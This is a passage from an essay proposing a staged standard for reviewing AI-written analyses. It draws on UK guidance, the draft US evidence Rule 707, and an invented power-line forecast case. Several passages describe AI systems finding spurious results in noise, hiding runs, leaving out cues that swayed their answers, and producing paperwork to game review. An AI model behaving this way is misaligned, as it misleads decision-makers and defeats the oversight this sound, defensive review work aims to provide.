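The current edition of the Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025) dates from July 1, 2025, and replaced one from 2015. It is guidance, but it marks some items as mandatory, including the separation of analyst and assurer. The UK government updated the broader standard behind it, *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), in August 2025.

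The guide itself describes how quality checks at England's Department for Education missed an error in the calculation of school funding for 2024–25. An outside review later praised the team for being open about the mistake. We can learn little about the checks from one missed error without knowing how many they caught. The energy department trains reviewers on a sabotaged model, and this practice could help to supply that number.

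### AI evidence in US courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must decide whether to admit expert testimony before a jury weighs it. The party offering the testimony has to show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts, its methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case.

The rule doesn't clearly apply when a witness who knows nothing about an AI system simply runs it and reports the output. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four tests to that output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May 2026 after public comment. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate.

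The committee's draft note includes questions that any reviewer could use. Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to this case? Which records does it keep, and which does it delete? Can someone else reproduce the output? Have independent evaluators had access?

Rule 702 is in force, but Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee chose not to advance it in May, which put it more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the US Justice Department had argued that existing rules covered AI evidence. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

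Rule 702 also shows that people may not apply a written test as intended. The committee amended the rule in 2023 partly because many courts had been letting juries weigh its requirements instead of first deciding whether the testimony met them.

### Three practices compared

The five professions all examine data, methods and assumptions, and most have someone other than the author do the checking. Their agreement is some reason to do the same, but there is little evidence that any of these standards makes conclusions more accurate. Research on forecasting, peer review and process supervision provides better measurements, though each of these practices covers only part of reviewing an analysis.

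| | Forecast verification | Peer review | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The stated probability | The manuscript, or the plan in a Registered Report | Each step of the reasoning |
| When | After the outcome | Usually before publication | During training, or once the steps exist |
| Who judges | Anyone with the result and a scoring rule | Researchers in the same field | People, or models trained to check steps |
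| Main error | Mistaking luck for skill when outcomes are few | Missing serious faults and disagreeing about the verdict | Approving sound-looking steps that didn't produce the answer |
| What to borrow | A precise question, a probability, a baseline and later scoring | Knowledge of the field, and review of the plan before results exist | A verdict on each step, so that the author knows what to fix |

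None of the three normally includes searching through discarded runs or comparing the system's answers to related questions. Those checks have to come from the work on AI scientist systems and on forecasting consistency.

### The standard

The table lists the checks in the order to do them. Most of the early ones take little effort, and a failure there can make the later ones pointless.

| Step | Evidence required | Pass condition | What failure means |
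|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and plan | A dated plan that the commissioner approved before the analyst saw any results | A stranger could tell from the wording whether the conclusion came true, and the plan fixes the main choices | Return the plan. Treat any results that already exist as exploratory. |
| 2. Data and provenance | The data, the sources and a trace for each number | The key numbers and a random sample of the rest match their sources, and the data suit the question | Correct and rerun. Reject the report if a source is invented. |
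| 3. Method | The code, and a log of every run that the analyst can't edit | A rerun gives the same result, the code follows the plan, and the report accounts for every run | Treat the results as unverified. |
| 4. Reasoning | The argument in separate steps, with the background to each | No step that the conclusion needs is flawed, and the report identifies any that remain open | Return flawed steps. Carry open ones into step 5. |
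| 5. Stated uncertainty | A probability or range, and a baseline | The range reflects the open steps, and evidence justifies any departure from the baseline | Revise the number or withdraw it. |
| 6. Outcome-free tests | Answers from new sessions to related questions and altered requests | The answers fit together, change with relevant inputs and ignore irrelevant ones | Don't rely on the system's own judgment for any step that remains open. |
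| 7. Independent review | Specific faults listed by reviewers who had no part in the work and whose error rates someone has measured | No serious fault remains after the author replies, in the opinion of someone with no stake | Go back to the step where the fault arose. |
| 8. Verdict | The record of the first seven steps | A named person accepts the analysis for a stated use until a stated date | Reject it, or accept it for a smaller decision. |

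A reviewer shouldn't judge an analysis by adding up scores for its steps. Perfect references can't make up for a flawed step that the conclusion depends on, and an error in a paragraph nobody will use is no reason to reject the whole report.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

Few analyses warrant all of this. The Federal Reserve's guidance ties the effort to how much depends on a model and what the bank uses it for. The AQuA Book gives other reasons for closer checking, such as a new method, a complex analysis or a decision that rests on a single piece of evidence. A simple standard might have three levels of review.

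| Stakes | Example | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|
| Low: cheap and easy to reverse | Choosing which ferry lines to survey | A precise question, a trace of 20 random numbers and one AI reviewer |
| Medium: costly but reversible | Renewing a ferry subsidy for a year | All eight steps, with one AI reviewer and one person from the field |
| High: very costly or permanent | Building a power line | All eight steps, a rerun on a separate machine, a second analysis of the same data and at least two people from the field |

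The objection that review costs too much is often correct at the low end, and a rough calculation shows where it stops being so. The reviewer in the earlier example flagged 360 of 1,000 analyses, and 120 of the flagged analyses were seriously flawed. If each review costs $2,000 and an expert charges $5,000 to settle each flag, the average cost per analysis is $2,000 + 0.36 × $5,000 = $3,800.

This review catches a flawed analysis 12% of the time, so it pays for itself if acting on a flawed analysis costs more than $3,800/0.12, or about $32,000. This assumes that the expert settles every flag correctly and that every flawed analysis would have led to a bad decision. If only half of them would have, the break-even point doubles to about $63,000. A bad decision about a power line would cost far more than either amount, but a bad choice of survey sites probably wouldn't.

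When time is short, the AQuA Book advises dealing with the greatest risks first and telling the commissioner which ones remain. For an AI-written report, that usually means starting with the few numbers and assumptions that would reverse the recommendation if they were wrong.

### An invented case: data centers in 2036

This example and its figures are invented. A grid company must decide whether to build a $600 million power line. Data centers in its region draw 800 megawatts on average, and the company will need the line if they draw more than 2,000 megawatts in 2036. Needing the line and not having it would cost about $1 billion, so building makes sense if the chance of needing it is above 60%. The company asks an AI system for a forecast.

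The stakes are high, so the company uses the full standard. It begins by replacing "How fast will data centers grow?" with a question that somebody can settle in 2037. The answer will be the average metered demand of all data centers with a connection above 5 megawatts during 2036, according to the company's first published figures. The plan fixes the following formula:

demand in 2036 = current demand + (capacity in applications × share built × average use)

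"Capacity in applications" is the total that developers have asked to connect, as of September 30, 2026. The plan also requires the system to run the analysis five times, report every run, and recommend building only if the probability is above 60%. Without such limits, AI agents have found "significant" results in pure noise more than half the time. But the plan lets the system estimate the share of capacity that will be built, which will cause problems later.

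The report arrives a day later. Developers have applied to connect 6,000 megawatts. The system predicts that they will build half of it and use 60% of the built capacity on average. This adds 1,800 megawatts, for a forecast of 2,600. The report gives an 80% range of 1,900 to 3,400 megawatts and an 85% chance of passing 2,000. It recommends building the line.

Every number traces to its source, including the 6,000 megawatts. But a simple program finds pairs of applications from the same developer for the same capacity. Each of these developers had applied at two sites but planned to build at only one. Removing the duplicates cuts the total to 5,000 megawatts and the forecast to 2,300. A provenance check couldn't have caught the duplicates, because the report's figures match the register.

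The method passes because the platform's log contains five runs, all five appear in the report, and the code gives the same result on another machine. A reviewer couldn't have told from the report alone whether any runs were missing.

The one open step in the reasoning is the 50% share, which nobody can confirm and on which the recommendation depends. The system took it from a trade association's survey, in which developers predicted how much they would build. In this region, developers have built only 30% of the capacity in past applications. At 30%, demand in 2036 would be 1,700 megawatts and the company wouldn't need the line. Demand would pass 2,000 megawatts only if the share exceeded 40%.

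The stated uncertainty does not meet the standard because the code varied the average use but held the share built at 50% in every simulation. A forecast based on the region's own history is 1,700 megawatts, which is below the report's range.

The reviewer then opens new sessions for the outcome-free tests. The system gives an 85% chance that demand will pass 2,000 megawatts and, when asked separately, a 17% chance that it won't. These add up to 102%, which is close enough to 100%. Next, the reviewer removes the company's cover letter, which said the company hoped to start building in the spring. The average estimate of the share built is 41% over five runs without the letter, down from 50%. The system's reasoning had never mentioned the letter, but models' stated reasoning often leaves out cues that influenced their answers.

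An AI reviewer from another developer finds the problem with the simulations but nothing else important. A grid engineer notices that the formula counts only projects that had applied by 2026, even though a data center that applies in 2030 could easily be running by 2036. AI reviewers often miss omissions like this one. It matters because it makes the forecast too low, while the duplicates and the cover letter made it too high.

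The company sends the report back. The system revises it without the letter and adds a term for later projects. The revised report gives a 60% chance that the share built stays near 30% and a 40% chance that it exceeds 40%. If the share stays near 30%, demand will pass 2,000 megawatts only if later projects add more than 300, which the report gives a 40% chance. Demand therefore falls short only if the share stays near 30% *and* later projects add no more than 300 megawatts. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the chance of needing the line is 64%.

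That is just above the company's 60% threshold, but the recommendation isn't robust. No reviewer can tell whether the chance of a low share is 60% or 70%, and at 70% the chance of needing the line would fall to 58%, which would reverse the recommendation.

The company's planning director therefore accepts the forecast for a smaller decision, which is to spend $15 million on the route and permits. The director signs this verdict and records the open step as the reason for not approving the line. The verdict expires at the end of 2028, when the company will know how many of the current applicants have started building.

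### Scoring the verdicts later

A review office needs records to check whether its standard works. For each analysis, it should archive the original and revised forecasts, the result of each step, the verdict and the date. It should also ask each reviewer for the probability that the conclusion will hold, so that it can calculate the reviewer's Brier score once the outcome is known.

The archive must include rejected analyses. If the office tracks only the ones it accepted and 70% turn out to be right, it can't tell whether the rejected ones were right less often. Rejected forecasts are usually easy to check, because the event happens or doesn't regardless of the reviewer's decision. The power line is a harder case, since building it might attract data centers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The forecast should therefore specify whether it assumes the line exists.

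In 2037 the office can score both versions of the electricity forecast, with lower scores being better. If demand passes 2,000 megawatts, the flawed original forecast of 85% scores 0.02 and the revised forecast of 64% scores 0.13, so the original does better. If demand falls short, the original scores 0.72 and the revision 0.41. Anyone who later judges the review should therefore do so from the archived record before learning how much electricity the data centers used.

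The system can also forecast demand in 2027 and the share of applications under construction by the end of 2028, so some of its forecasts can be checked before 2037. If it gets both badly wrong, its forecast for 2036 deserves less trust, although getting them right mostly shows that it can forecast two years ahead.

Finding out whether a check predicts which conclusions will hold up takes many analyses. Suppose conclusions hold up for 70% of the analyses that pass a check and 55% of those that fail it. An office would need about 160 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 analyses a year, that would take at least eight years, so offices that use the same checks should pool their records.

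If a check's results don't predict outcomes, the check may be useless, or it may work so well that every analysis passes. For example, AI systems that know they must report every run may stop hiding runs, and the archive would then contain no failures to compare. To find out which is true, an office could skip the check on a random half of its low-stakes analyses, without telling the author which half, and compare the outcomes. If the two halves do equally well once enough outcomes are known, the office should drop or replace the check.

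### Does it reward paperwork?

An AI system can write a plan, an assumptions log and a discussion of limitations in seconds, whether or not they affected its answer. People can also learn to satisfy a standard without improving their work, as some forecasters in the tournament did when their rewards depended on their process.

The best protection is to give no credit for a document just because it exists. The log and the code matter because someone can compare the log with the platform's own record and run the code. The reviewer can also keep some details private, such as which numbers to trace and which related questions to ask. In the electricity case, a polished section on uncertainty would not have helped, because the reviewer checked the code and found the share fixed at 50%.

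This standard protects some steps from gaming better than others. The reasoning step is the easiest to game because it relies most on written text, and developers could train systems on reports that passed. Planting flaws in some reports would show whether reviewers still catch them, but only outcomes can show whether reports with sound-looking arguments still tend to reach accurate conclusions.

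### Does it reject good work that nobody can follow?

A future system might forecast electricity demand better than any person but be unable to explain how. A reviewer applying the standard would probably reject its report at the reasoning step, and the company would lose a good forecast.

In the draft of Rule 707, the committee thinks a court should usually exclude an AI system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But an expert could still support the result by showing how developers trained the system and providing validation studies with a low error rate. The Federal Reserve similarly accepts that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. A reviewer could make the same exception and accept a strong record on similar questions in place of an explanation.

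The record has to be long enough to show that the error rate is low. If a system gets 60 out of 60 independent, similar cases right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. A record that long is achievable for reading medical scans or predicting next month's electricity demand. Nobody has 60 resolved ten-year forecasts from a current AI system, so the exception doesn't help with forecasts for 2036, and the standard will reject some that would have proved accurate.

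How much the grid company loses by rejecting the forecast depends on what it does with it afterwards. It could treat the forecast as a hint, as the mathematicians studying knots did with their neural network. If an opaque system gives a 95% chance of needing the line and the reviewed analysis gives 64%, the company can vary the inputs to find out what drives the difference. It might discover a planned tax break that was left out of the reviewed analysis, which a person could then confirm. If it finds nothing, it still has the route and permits, and can look again in 2028.
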